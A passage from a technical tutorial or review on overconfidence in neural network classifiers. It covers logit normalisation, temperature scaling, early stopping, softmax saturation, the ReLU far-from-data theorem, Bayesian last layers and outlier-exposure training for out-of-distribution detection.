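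Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, fixed the norm during training. Their method, LogitNorm, divides each image's logits by their own norm and by a constant τ before the softmax. With τ = 0.04, every CIFAR-10 image enters the softmax with a norm of 25, so the network can lower its loss only by changing the proportions among the logits. They trained a 40-layer Wide ResNet and measured how many unfamiliar images softmax confidence accepted, averaged over six collections. They also tried a simple penalty on the norm:

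| Training | Norm, CIFAR-10 | Norm, house numbers | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.5% |
| Cross-entropy with norm penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.7% |

Accuracy barely changed with LogitNorm, from 94.75% to 94.69%. Wei and colleagues attribute the confusion between familiar and unfamiliar images to the growth of the logits. The middle row is evidence against the simplest version of that claim, because the penalty shrank the logits more than sixfold and made detection worse. It shrank them by nearly the same factor on both kinds of image, whereas LogitNorm left familiar images with logit norms three times as large as those of the house numbers. The relative size of the logits on the two kinds of image seems to matter here, and shrinking them all together doesn't change it.

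LogitNorm also made the raw confidence useless as a probability. ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.20% to 66.95% because the trained network's unnormalised logits are tiny. With ten classes, an image whose logit norm is 1.48 can't have a confidence above about 35%. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.41%, slightly better than the 0.66% that cross-entropy reached with the same correction. Someone who adopts LogitNorm for detection therefore has to fit a temperature before using its confidence as a probability.

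### Overconfidence in small models

Researchers often attribute overconfidence to overparameterisation, which means having more adjustable numbers than training examples. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that it can occur without this. They studied logistic regression, which is in effect a two-class network with only a last layer. Their theorem assumes that:

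- the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution;
- a logistic model of the same form generated the labels, so the classifier could in principle be exactly right;
- nothing penalises large weights;
- the number of examples n and the number of weights d both grow without limit, while d/n approaches a small constant.

Under these conditions the classifier is overconfident at every confidence level between 50% and 100%, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. The weight vector partly fits noise in the sample, which makes it longer without making it more accurate. Unlike in the two-class example with perfect training accuracy, the training loss here has a minimum at finite weights, and the classifier is overconfident even at that minimum.

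In simulations with 100 weights, the effect appeared with 400 to 10,000 examples and was stronger with fewer. Bai and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to five classes of CIFAR-10, using 25,000 images, each represented by 3,072 numbers. The fitted model was overconfident on the real labels, and more so on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model. Overconfidence isn't mathematically inevitable, though. When they replaced the logistic curve with one designed to produce underconfidence, the classifier became underconfident, but only for predictions between about 50% and 51%.

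The theorem doesn't quantify how much of a deep network's overconfidence arises this way, but it implies that the check is worth running even when training accuracy is below 100%.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied the opposite case, where the labels contain noise and the model has at least as many effective weights as training examples. The model can then fit every training label, including the noisy ones, and its weights keep growing while their direction settles. They proved that if training stops at the right moment, the model's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data increase. If training never stops, the test loss grows without limit and the calibration error doesn't go away. The right moment depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so the proof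 doesn't give a way to find it.

### When to stop training

Early stopping can make deep networks less accurate. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks with cross-entropy and chose the epoch with the lowest validation ECE, calibration improved but the networks made significantly more errors. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) explain this conflict by splitting the loss into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part that the best possible remapping of the output probabilities would remove. Refinement error is the rest, and reflects how well the outputs tell the classes apart. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minima at different epochs, and the epoch with the lowest total loss minimised neither. They recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, then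 correcting the confidence. Across two network designs and three image datasets, this gave a lower final test loss than choosing by the uncorrected loss.

The same paper reviews evidence that large models trained in a single pass over their data are often well calibrated, and that fine-tuning can undo this. The derivation suggests that a single pass helps calibration because each example is new to the network, so the training loss behaves like a held-out loss and penalises excess confidence. Fine-tuning, by contrast, usually repeats a small dataset many times.

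Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked calibration separately on training and test images in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, larger leads bring its confidence closer to its 100% accuracy, which improves its training calibration. In their experiments on small networks, training ECE fell towards zero while test ECE often stayed high or rose. Muon, a recent optimiser that evens out the sizes of the components of each update, produced unusually large leads on training images and severe overconfidence on test images.

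They argue that many of these leads collapse when the image changes slightly. Their remedy adds two penalties to cross-entropy, one for predictions that change under small, deliberately harmful alterations and another for leads that change steeply with the input. For a ResNet-20 trained with Muon on CIFAR-10, test ECE fell from 0.065 to 0.019 and accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.7%. With the SAM optimiser, which already gave good calibration, ECE fell only from 0.020 to 0.017. This suggests that the thing to reduce is the difference between leads on training and test images, and that large leads do little damage if they carry over to test images.

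A more direct intervention is to block the rescaling. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* (Hedges, 2025) removes the part of each update that points along the existing weights. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels, this method was as accurate as ordinary training and had lower test loss and less overconfidence. Hedges also proved that, in a simplified setting, the method stops where the loss can be reduced further only by raising confidence, not by improving the boundary between classes.

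### Saturation

Extreme logit growth also makes confidence scores hard to tell apart, because the confidence curve flattens near 1. At 99% confidence, adding 1 to the top logit raises confidence by less than one percentage point. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* points out that an image far from the boundary and another ten times further away then get practically the same score. The scores still differ in exact arithmetic, but computers store a limited number of digits. With two classes, confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the top logit leads by more than about 8 in 16-bit format, 17 in the usual 32-bit format, or 37 in 64-bit format.

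If two images have leads of 20 and 40, the softmax rounds both confidences to 1 in 32-bit format, so no threshold on confidence can separate them. Dividing the logits by 10 before the softmax gives leads of 2 and 4, and confidences of 88% and 98%.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports finding this effect by accident, when storing logits in 16-bit format to save disk space made the ranking of errors much worse. Returning to 32 bits didn't fully fix the problem. For a Vision Transformer, rounding lowered the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by 9% on CIFAR-10 and 5.47% on BREEDS, a benchmark built from ImageNet. The paper recommends 64-bit logits or temperature scaling before the softmax.

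Computing the AUROC from the same logits in 32-bit and 64-bit format, at the same temperature, tests for saturation. Any improvement in 64-bit comes from undoing the rounding. Comparing different temperatures isolates saturation less well, because with three or more classes a new temperature can also reorder inputs that never saturated. Moving from T = 1 to T = 3, for example, swaps every pair of inputs whose confidences cross anywhere in between. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) argues that such reordering requires finely tuned logits and is therefore very rare, but that is true only of inputs tied at one exact temperature.

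### Running the test

The check compares versions of the network saved at regular intervals during training. It measures each version's accuracy, loss and average lead of the top class over the runner-up, using held-out images from the same source as the training data. The logit norm is often used instead of the lead, but adding the same constant to every logit changes the norm without changing any probability. Subtracting each image's mean logit before computing the norm prevents this.

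The next step is to fit a temperature on half of the held-out images and compute the loss on the other half, before and after the correction. Under the approach of Berta and colleagues, the drop in loss estimates the calibration error, and the remaining loss estimates the refinement error. At s = 5 in the two-class example, a temperature of 2.3 lowers the test loss from 0.51 to 0.33, and no rescaling can lower it further. In a real network, a single temperature may miss some of the miscalibration, so part of the remaining loss may still be correctable.

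| Held-out loss as the leads grow | The same loss after temperature scaling | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls or stays level | Training is inflating the logits |
| Rises | Rises | The network is getting worse at telling the classes apart |
| Falls | Falls | No harmful inflation so far |

Like the first row, a fitted temperature well above 1 suggests that training has inflated the confidence. The networks that Mukhoti and colleagues trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 needed temperatures between 2.1 and 2.8. A temperature below 1, which some recent underconfident classifiers need, is evidence against inflation. Fitting the temperature on training images can make the overconfidence worse, because if the network classifies all of them correctly, the best temperature is as close to zero as the software allows.

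### What a good temperature fit proves

In the 2017 experiments, a single temperature reduced the 110-layer ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. Guo and colleagues also tried a correction with a separate multiplier for each class, and it learned nearly the same multiplier for all of them. Berta and colleagues show that a single temperature removes all of the calibration error when a linear classifier does better than chance and the two classes are equally common, with inputs that form Gaussian clouds of the same shape centred symmetrically around zero. A good fit from a single temperature is therefore evidence that the logits were too large by a roughly constant factor on those images.

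A fitted temperature above 1 doesn't show why the logits are too large. A network might be 99.3% confident and 99.3% accurate on clean photographs. If blur reduces its accuracy to 90% but leaves its confidence unchanged, a temperature of 2.3 corrects its calibration on the blurred photographs, as it did in the two-class example, even though training didn't inflate its confidence.

A good fit can also hide errors that cancel. With two classes, minimising the cross-entropy makes the following sum zero over the images used for the fit:

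Σᵢ mᵢ (confidenceᵢ − correctᵢ) = 0

Here mᵢ is the lead on image i, and correctᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This single equation covers thousands of predictions, so it can hold even when the confidence is wrong for large groups of images. Suppose half the images come from one camera and half from another, every lead is the same, and accuracy is 98% on the first camera's images and 82% on the second's. The fitted temperature gives every image a confidence of 90%. The ECE is zero, but confidence is 8 points too low for the first camera and 8 points too high for the second. Measuring calibration separately for each camera would reveal these errors.

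Retraining with more weight decay, or with focal loss, and then refitting the temperature gives stronger evidence about the cause. If the temperature moves towards 1 while accuracy holds steady, logit growth was probably contributing to the inflated confidence. Some doubt remains, because a new loss also changes the features the network learns.

A temperature that corrects confidence on familiar images may not help with unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, and a temperature of 2.8 reduced its ECE from 4.41% to 1.09%. But when they used the entropy of its softmax probabilities to separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, the AUROC was 61.7% before the correction and 59.7% after it. The same architecture trained with focal loss at γ = 3 scored 96.7% without any correction, so the overall scale of the logits doesn't fully explain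 the cross-entropy network's trouble with house numbers.

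## Checking whether confidence grows with distance from the training data

Rescaling the logits can't remove softmax extrapolation, the high confidence that comes from features far from any class boundary. The lead of class k over class j is a linear function of the final-layer features h:

zₖ − zⱼ = (wₖ − wⱼ) · h + (bₖ − bⱼ)

One class's lead in score over the other is zero on the boundary between them and grows in proportion to the distance from it. The formula for this lead doesn't include the positions of the training clusters, so features far beyond the cat cluster, on the side away from the dogs, get a more confident "cat" than a typical cat's features do. The earlier layers determine whether any input produces such features.

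### The theorem for ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost any input can reach a confidence as close to 1 as you like if you multiply all its values by a large enough number. Their theorem assumes that:

- the network combines fully connected, convolutional or residual layers, with max or average pooling;
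- its only activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or leaky ReLU, which shrinks them instead;
- input values have no upper limit;
- no two classes have identical coefficients in the linear formulas that step 1 describes.

Then for almost every input x there is a class whose probability at a·x approaches 1 as a grows. The exceptions take up no volume in the input space. The proof has four steps.

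1. For a given input, each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero. Once you fix which units do which, only weighted sums remain, so the logits are a linear formula, Vx + c, with one row of coefficients vₖ in V for each class. Each on-off pattern holds in a convex region with flat sides. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

2. As a grows, the point a·x moves along a ray from the origin. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back. With finitely many regions, the ray crosses finitely many borders and then stays in one region for good.

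3. In that last region, the lead of class k over class j is a(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + cₖ − cⱼ. Let k be the class with the largest vₖ·x. Since no two rows of V are identical, ties occur only on flat sheets that have no volume. Without a tie, the lead of class k over every rival grows without limit.

4. The probability of class k is 1/(1 + Σⱼ exp(−lead over j)), summed over the rivals. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the probability approaches 1.

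Take two classes and suppose the lead in the last region is 0.2a − 1:

| a | Lead | Confidence | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 19 | 0.99999999 | 0.9999 |

When a is below 5, the other class has the higher score, so confidence along this ray falls before it rises. A temperature of 2 delays the rise but doesn't prevent it.

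Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network having identical rows unless its output is constant. The theorem also holds for networks with batch normalisation, because a trained network applies it with fixed numbers, which makes it another linear step.

The growth isn't a property of the softmax alone. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples, so all the logits fade to zero far away. Hein and colleagues proved that with K classes every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

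r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where γ sets how narrow the bumps are and A is the largest total difference between two classes' bump heights. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 beyond a distance of about 2.6.

The theorem doesn't apply to many newer designs because they aren't piecewise linear. Vision Transformers and ConvNeXt use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of an input's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying large activations by 50 barely changes the layer's output. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that one such layer is enough to keep a network's outputs stable far from the data. If every path through the network passes through one, the logits have an upper limit. That limit may still be too high to prevent overconfidence, since a logit lead of 9 already gives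 99.99% confidence.

### Shifts in a single feature

Real shifts often affect only one measurement. In *Know Your Limits* (2021), Ulmer and Cinà multiplied a single feature by a growing number. By the same convexity argument, the input ends up in one region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. The rate for class k and feature d is one entry of V.

They assume that V has no zero entries in that region and conclude that the class probabilities settle at fixed values. If the entries for feature d are also different for every class, one class ends up with a probability of 1. If two classes shared the largest entry, they would split the probability between them.

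The result extends to groups of networks, such as ensembles, if the first assumption holds for every member. Ulmer and Cinà proved that four uncertainty scores converge to fixed values: the highest averaged probability, the entropy of the averaged probabilities, the variance of the members' probabilities, and the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures disagreement among members.

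An ensemble's averaged probabilities can settle at fixed values well short of certainty. Suppose three of five networks end up giving class A a probability near 1, and the other two give class B a probability near 1. The averages then stay near 0.6 and 0.4 however much farther the feature moves, so they still reflect the disagreement. If all five networks favor class A this strongly, the average is also near 1 and provides no warning.

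Ulmer and Cinà illustrated this with a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. Uncertainty was constant over large areas away from the points, except along decision boundaries. A boundary parallel to an axis violates the no-zeros assumption, because moving along it doesn't change the prediction. In one plot, only about 6.3% of the points violated the assumption. An ensemble whose training pushed its members to differ showed less of this constant certainty. The proof doesn't cover categorical features, which can't grow without limit, or GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU common in language models.

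### Treating the last layer's weights as uncertain

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, changed only the last layer. They replaced its single list of weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights μ. Its covariance Σ describes how loosely the training data determine them. For two classes, the lead then has mean μ·h and variance hᵀΣh. Averaging the probability over this distribution gives approximately

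confidence ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−|z|)), with z = μ·h / √(1 + (π/8) hᵀΣh)

Far from the data, doubling the input roughly doubles h. The numerator doubles, but so does the square root, because the variance quadruples. So z approaches a constant, whose size is at most

‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min)

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction that the data determine best. A positive λ_min therefore keeps confidence below 1.

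Suppose the lead in the example above still averages 0.2a − 1 but has a standard deviation of 0.2a. Confidence is then 0.75 at a = 20 and 0.81 at a = 50, and it levels off at 0.83. With half that standard deviation, it levels off at 0.96, which is still far too high for an input unlike anything in the training set.

The same three researchers addressed this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) by adding infinitely many random ReLU features that have almost no effect near the training data. The variance then grows with the cube of the distance, so the square root grows faster than the lead and z shrinks to zero. They proved that confidence falls to 1/K for any number of classes K. Engineers can add these features to a trained network that already has a Gaussian distribution over its weights.

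The first paper's theorem covers two classes only, but its experiments go further. This is how a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 behaved with ordinary weights and with a Gaussian last layer:

| Test images | Average confidence, ordinary | Average confidence, Gaussian | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 92.8% | | |
| House numbers | 62.5% | 45.9% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
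| LSUN scenes | 74.5% | 57.4% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Random noise multiplied by 2,000 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 10.9% | 100% |

Kristiadi and colleagues set the width of the distribution partly by rewarding low confidence on unmagnified noise, so the noise result is weaker evidence of a complete solution than it appears. The last-layer method also failed on MNIST, where confidence on magnified noise stayed at 99.9%. A Gaussian approximation over all the layers reduced it to 55.6%. Li, Lu and colleagues showed that the last-layer method also loses its effect as the training set grows, because more data leave less uncertainty about the weights.

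### Whether real inputs get that far

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values can't grow without limit. Pearce and colleagues add that images with scaled-up pixel values aren't the unfamiliar inputs people worry about, and question whether a digit scaled up this way should count as unfamiliar at all. They also think the usual two-dimensional plots of this problem mislead, because a network can extract little from two input numbers, and scaling them up is the most obvious way to make an outlier. Unfamiliar images can differ in other ways, as a photograph of a shoe differs from a digit.

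Pearce and colleagues attributed more of the failure on standard benchmarks to overlapping features than to extrapolation, and the table above supports them. The ordinary network was 98.7% confident about magnified noise, yet its confidence already separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images well. Fixing the overconfidence on magnified noise raised the AUROC for that separation by only 0.6 points. Average confidence was lower on real unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, partly because unfamiliar images often activate the learned features only weakly.

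High confidence doesn't always require extreme inputs, however. Hein and colleagues looked for the smallest factor by which they could multiply an image of uniform noise to get 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then projected the scaled images back into the valid range of brightness. On every dataset, at least 98.7% of the results still had confidence above 95%.

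The projected images are valid image files but strange ones, because multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and cutting it off at full brightness sets about 88% of the colour values to the maximum. They also no longer lie on the original ray, so the theorem doesn't explain why the network is confident about them.

The theorem matters more for tables of measurements, where a column may have no upper limit. The 2020 version of *Know Your Limits* gives the examples of predicting mortgage default from past debt and cardiovascular complications from body mass index. In both, risk should rise with the feature, and a good model learns this, so high confidence about an enormous debt may be correct. But if a clerk enters a debt in cents instead of dollars, the value is a hundred times too large, and a ReLU network may predict default with near certainty.

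Clipping every column to its training range stops confidence from growing with distance, because the coefficients in the last region all become zero and the theorem's last condition is no longer met. Clipping also hides the error, since the network then treats the mistyped debt as equal to the largest one in the training set. The software should therefore record every value it clips.

### Running the test and reading it

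The test multiplies each of a few hundred held-out inputs by 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, and records the predicted class, its confidence and its logit lead over the runner-up each time. For tabular data, it also scales one column at a time. The plot should show the lead as well as the confidence, because confidence soon flattens near 1, while the lead becomes a straight line once the input reaches its last linear region. For images, a second run clips pixel values to the valid range, and a final check measures confidence on unscaled noise and on real images that belong to none of the classes.

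The choice of origin affects what the test measures. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ray starts at a black image and multiplication brightens the picture. If the software first subtracts the average image, the ray starts at that average and multiplication exaggerates how the picture differs from it.

For a ReLU network, the theorem guarantees that confidence eventually approaches 1 in almost every direction, so you can't learn anything about a particular network by finding this. The useful number is the multiplier at which confidence passes the threshold in use. A multiplier of 40 on an income column is a real danger if a unit error can produce 100. There is no such danger if an image would need pixels eight times brighter than white, since valid images can't contain them.

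Stopping too early can cause the opposite error. In the example, someone who scaled the input only up to a = 5 would see confidence fall to 0.50 and conclude that the network becomes unsure far from its data.

Noise is a poor substitute for real unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues trained a network whose confidence on plain noise was 10%, the lowest possible. But its confidence averaged 76.1% on CIFAR-100 photographs and 98.5% on noise optimized to raise that confidence.

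### Training on artificial or outside images

That network came from a method called CEDA, which adds noise images to training and penalises confidence on them:

loss = cross-entropy on real images + λ · average of log(highest probability) on noise

Half of each batch is noise, which the method makes from random pixels or shuffled training images and then blurs. A second method, ACET, first searches near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and then lowers the confidence there. These are the average confidences for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

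| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Test error stayed between 8.4% and 8.9%. Both methods greatly reduced confidence on house numbers, but neither reduced it on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images.

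Outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, uses real images from another collection instead of noise. The network is trained to assign equal probabilities to all classes for these images. Li, Lu and colleagues tried it on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Detection improved on most collections of unfamiliar classes, but not on MNIST, whose digits look very different from the photographs used as outliers. Accuracy fell on familiar images, and it fell by more than 10% on altered images that still belonged to the ten classes. They attribute this to training the network to be unsure about a large and varied set of inputs. For a system that must keep working in fog or with a new camera, the lost accuracy could outweigh the better detection.

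Another experiment trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for everything else. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to create ambiguous images close to the training data. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them, first encodes the training set. Optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, then divides a space of random points into cells, one for each code. The method selects the 10% of borders where the two cells' codes differ most in direction, blends those codes, and decodes the blends into images. It then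 trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on these images.

They compared the methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give average confidence:

| Training | Test error | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.8% | 84.2% | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| CEDA | 8.6% | 71.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| ACET | 6.9% | 82.2% | 82.4% | 10.0% |
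| Outlier exposure | 6.8% | 55.8% | 80.9% | 26.2% |
| Optimal transport | 7.5% | 13.2% | 64.8% | 10.0% |

ACET barely changed confidence on house numbers here, although in the original experiments it reduced that confidence from 80.0% to 26.3%. It still reduced confidence on uniform noise to 10%, but on another kind of noise only from 85.6% to 64.7%. Low confidence on one kind of artificial image therefore doesn't guarantee low confidence on another kind or on real images.

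The new method did best on both real collections, but it made more errors than ordinary training. Its test error on ImageNet was 26.4%, compared with 23.9%. Lower average confidence on unfamiliar images also doesn't guarantee that a threshold rejects more of them. On Textures, average confidence fell from 46.5% to 38.8%, but FPR@95 rose from 66.1% to 66.5%.

The reported calibration is also in doubt. On familiar ImageNet photographs, average confidence rose to 88.9% while accuracy fell to 73.6%, a gap of about 15 points. Tang and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.7%, but ECE can't be smaller than that gap, so the ECE and the averages can't describe the same outputs.

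### Why lower confidence doesn't identify the cause

A drop in confidence on house numbers after training on outside images does not show that the network had been extrapolating, because this training changes every layer. If the original problem was feature overlap, with house numbers mapped onto the features of trucks, the network could learn new features that separate them, and its confidence would also fall.

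ACET can lower confidence on house numbers without removing the growth in confidence along the rays. In the original experiments, it reduced confidence on house numbers by more than 50 points, but magnified noise still reached 99.9% confidence, as the theorem requires. The median multiplier only rose from 8.1 to 45.3. For the network trained on CIFAR-100, confidence on house numbers fell from 57.0% to 23.4% while the median multiplier stayed at 9.9.

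The optimal-transport method also shows that changing a classifier's confidence far from the data doesn't require training examples from far away. Its training images were closer to CIFAR-10 than those of any rival method, by a standard measure of the difference between image collections, yet training on them reduced confidence on uniform noise to 10%.

A more specific experiment uses the Gaussian last layer, which leaves the features alone and changes only how the network converts them into confidence. In the CIFAR-10 network, it raised AUROC by 0.6 points on house numbers and 0.8 on LSUN scenes, so this correction fixed little of the failure on real images. A different score computed from the same features could still do better, because the Gaussian correction doesn't directly measure whether an input's features lie outside the training clusters.

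## Checking how strongly an unfamiliar input activates the learned features

Softmax extrapolation can't be the usual result of real unfamiliar images, because softmax confidence separates them from familiar ones too well. If their features tended to land far from every class boundary, confidence on them would match or exceed confidence on familiar images, and the AUROC would be 50% or lower. Pearce and colleagues instead found AUROCs of 75% to 99% in studies up to 2021, and methods designed to measure uncertainty usually added only 1 to 5 points. Softmax confidence works about as well with more recent networks. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) tested five networks trained on ImageNet against four collections of unfamiliar images, and softmax confidence had an AUROC between 77% and 92%.

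Softmax confidence ranks an unfamiliar image below nearly all the familiar ones only if the image's features lie closer to a class boundary than theirs do. According to Pearce and colleagues, this tends to happen in trained networks because the last layer spreads its class directions evenly and the earlier layers respond mostly to patterns that help with the task.

### Splitting a logit into lengths and an angle

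The weighted sum in each logit equals a product of two lengths and a cosine:

zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θₖ + bₖ

The double bars mean length, calculated like the logit norm, and θₖ is the angle between the features h and the weights of class k. The cosine of θₖ is 1 if the features and weights point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The constants bₖ tend to be small in trained networks, so the analysis leaves them out.

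Halving the length of the features halves every logit, exactly as a temperature of 2 would, so shorter features mean lower confidence. The effect of their direction on confidence is less predictable. Pearce and colleagues give an example with two features and three classes, whose weights are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Features of (1, 0) point in the same direction as the third class's weights and give a confidence of 0.67. Features of (0.9, −0.44) have almost the same length and a cosine of 0.9 with those weights, but give a higher confidence of 0.70. Confidence rises because the first class's logit falls by 0.44, while the third class's falls by only 0.1.

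Even spacing rules out cases like this one. Class directions are evenly spaced when every pair has a cosine of −1/(K−1), where K is the number of classes. The angle between any two is then 120° for three classes, 96° for ten, and just over 90° for a thousand. Pearce and colleagues proved that, with even spacing, a lower best cosine always lowers confidence when there are two or three classes. They proved the same for large numbers of classes, where they could treat the directions as perpendicular.

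They summarise the effect of length and angle in a simplified formula. For three classes it is

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + 2 exp(−r(1/2 + c)))

where r is the length of the features and c is the best cosine, the one with the predicted class. The formula assumes evenly spaced class weights, all of length 1, and no constants. It also assumes that the cosine with each losing class stays at −1/2 whatever the value of c. This last assumption holds only when c = 1, because with evenly spaced directions the three cosines always add up to zero. The exact confidence therefore depends on where the rest of the feature vector points:

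| Length r | Best cosine c | Simplified formula | Exact confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.997 | 0.78 to 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.59 to 0.75 |

The lower end of each range applies when the features point partly towards one rival class, and the upper end when the rest of the vector is perpendicular to all three class directions. The formula correctly predicts whether each effect raises or lowers confidence, but it understates how much a poor match in angle lowers it. Pearce and colleagues say they traded accuracy for readability.

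For K classes, the 2 becomes K−1 and the 1/2 becomes 1/(K−1). With perfect alignment, 99% confidence requires a feature length of about 3.5 for three classes and 11.5 for a thousand. A feature length therefore means little unless you compare it with others from the same network.

### Evenly spaced class directions

Ordinary training pushes the last layer's weight vectors towards even spacing, because the loss is lowest when each class sits as far as possible from all the others. Pearce and colleagues proved this for cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights. They assumed that the K classes are equally common, that each class's features form a Gaussian cluster centred at a fixed distance from the origin, and that there are at least K−1 features. In trained networks, from small digit classifiers to an ImageNet network, they found that the weight vectors had similar lengths and were roughly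 evenly spaced. The spacing was less regular with many classes, because related classes such as dog breeds shared features and their weight vectors had slightly positive cosines.

The same geometry appears in neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues first described in networks trained long past the point where they fit their training data. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, defines it by three measurements:

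- the spread of features within each class shrinks to zero relative to the spread between classes;
- the class averages, measured from the overall average, become evenly spaced;
- each class's weights point towards that class's average.

In a fully collapsed network, every training image would have a best cosine of 1 once you subtracted the overall average from its features, so any input with a lower cosine would stand out.

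Real classifiers may collapse only partially. Rupa trained a network with cross-entropy for 600 epochs. It classified every training image correctly from epoch 10, but the ratio of within-class to between-class spread never fell below 0.076, and the criterion for collapse was 0.01. Rupa reached collapse by switching to squared-error training after 200 epochs. Partial collapse can still help with detection. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023), after the same subtraction, the features of familiar inputs had a higher average cosine with the predicted class's weights than those of unfamiliar inputs.

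These observations don't show that the spacing itself improves detection, so Pearce and colleagues fixed the spacing before training. They took a small convolutional network with 16 final-layer features, froze its last-layer weights in various arrangements, and trained the other layers to tell three handwritten digits apart. In one poor arrangement, two classes pointed in opposite directions and the third lay between them, as in the example with two features. They used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images.

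Every network classified about 99.5% of the test digits correctly, but AUROC was high only when the directions were evenly spaced or learned by the network. It was much lower with the other arrangements, which also had a higher cross-entropy loss. An engineer therefore can't judge the arrangement from accuracy. One of the poor arrangements wasn't fully frozen, because training failed until the researchers let its weights change. The experiment covers one small network and three classes, but it is good evidence of cause and effect because the researchers chose the arrangement themselves.

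Well-spaced directions alone don't prevent high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues also trained a network on points in a plane. It learned well-spaced directions too, but was still highly confident about points far from the training data. The difference must come from the earlier layers.

### Filtering for useful patterns

A convolutional filter responds most strongly when a patch of its input matches the filter's weights. In a digit classifier, training shapes the later filters around patterns that distinguish the classes, such as the loop of a 6 or the crossbar of a 7. A photograph of a shirt has few of these patterns, so its feature vector tends to be short. Any it does have rarely occur in the combination that a digit would have, so its best cosine with any class's weight vector tends to be low as well. Pearce and colleagues found both tendencies in ResNet-18 networks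 trained on several standard image datasets.

They also tested the idea on images that nobody had selected. They shrank the digits to 9 by 9 pixels, each either black or white, and trained a small convolutional network on them. Then they drew more than 100 million of the 2⁸¹ possible patterns at random and kept the five with the highest confidence for each digit. All of these were noisy but had visible traces of the digit.

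The result describes only the 50 most confident patterns, not the typical confidence on noise. It is compatible with the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues built, because a search algorithm can find inputs that random sampling would almost never produce.

Depth seems to strengthen the filtering. Pearce and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of convolutional blocks on either digits or clothing and tested them on the other collection. Accuracy soon stopped improving as they added blocks, but AUROC kept rising significantly. They attribute this to deeper filters covering more of the image and responding to larger patterns, which an unfamiliar image is less likely to contain.

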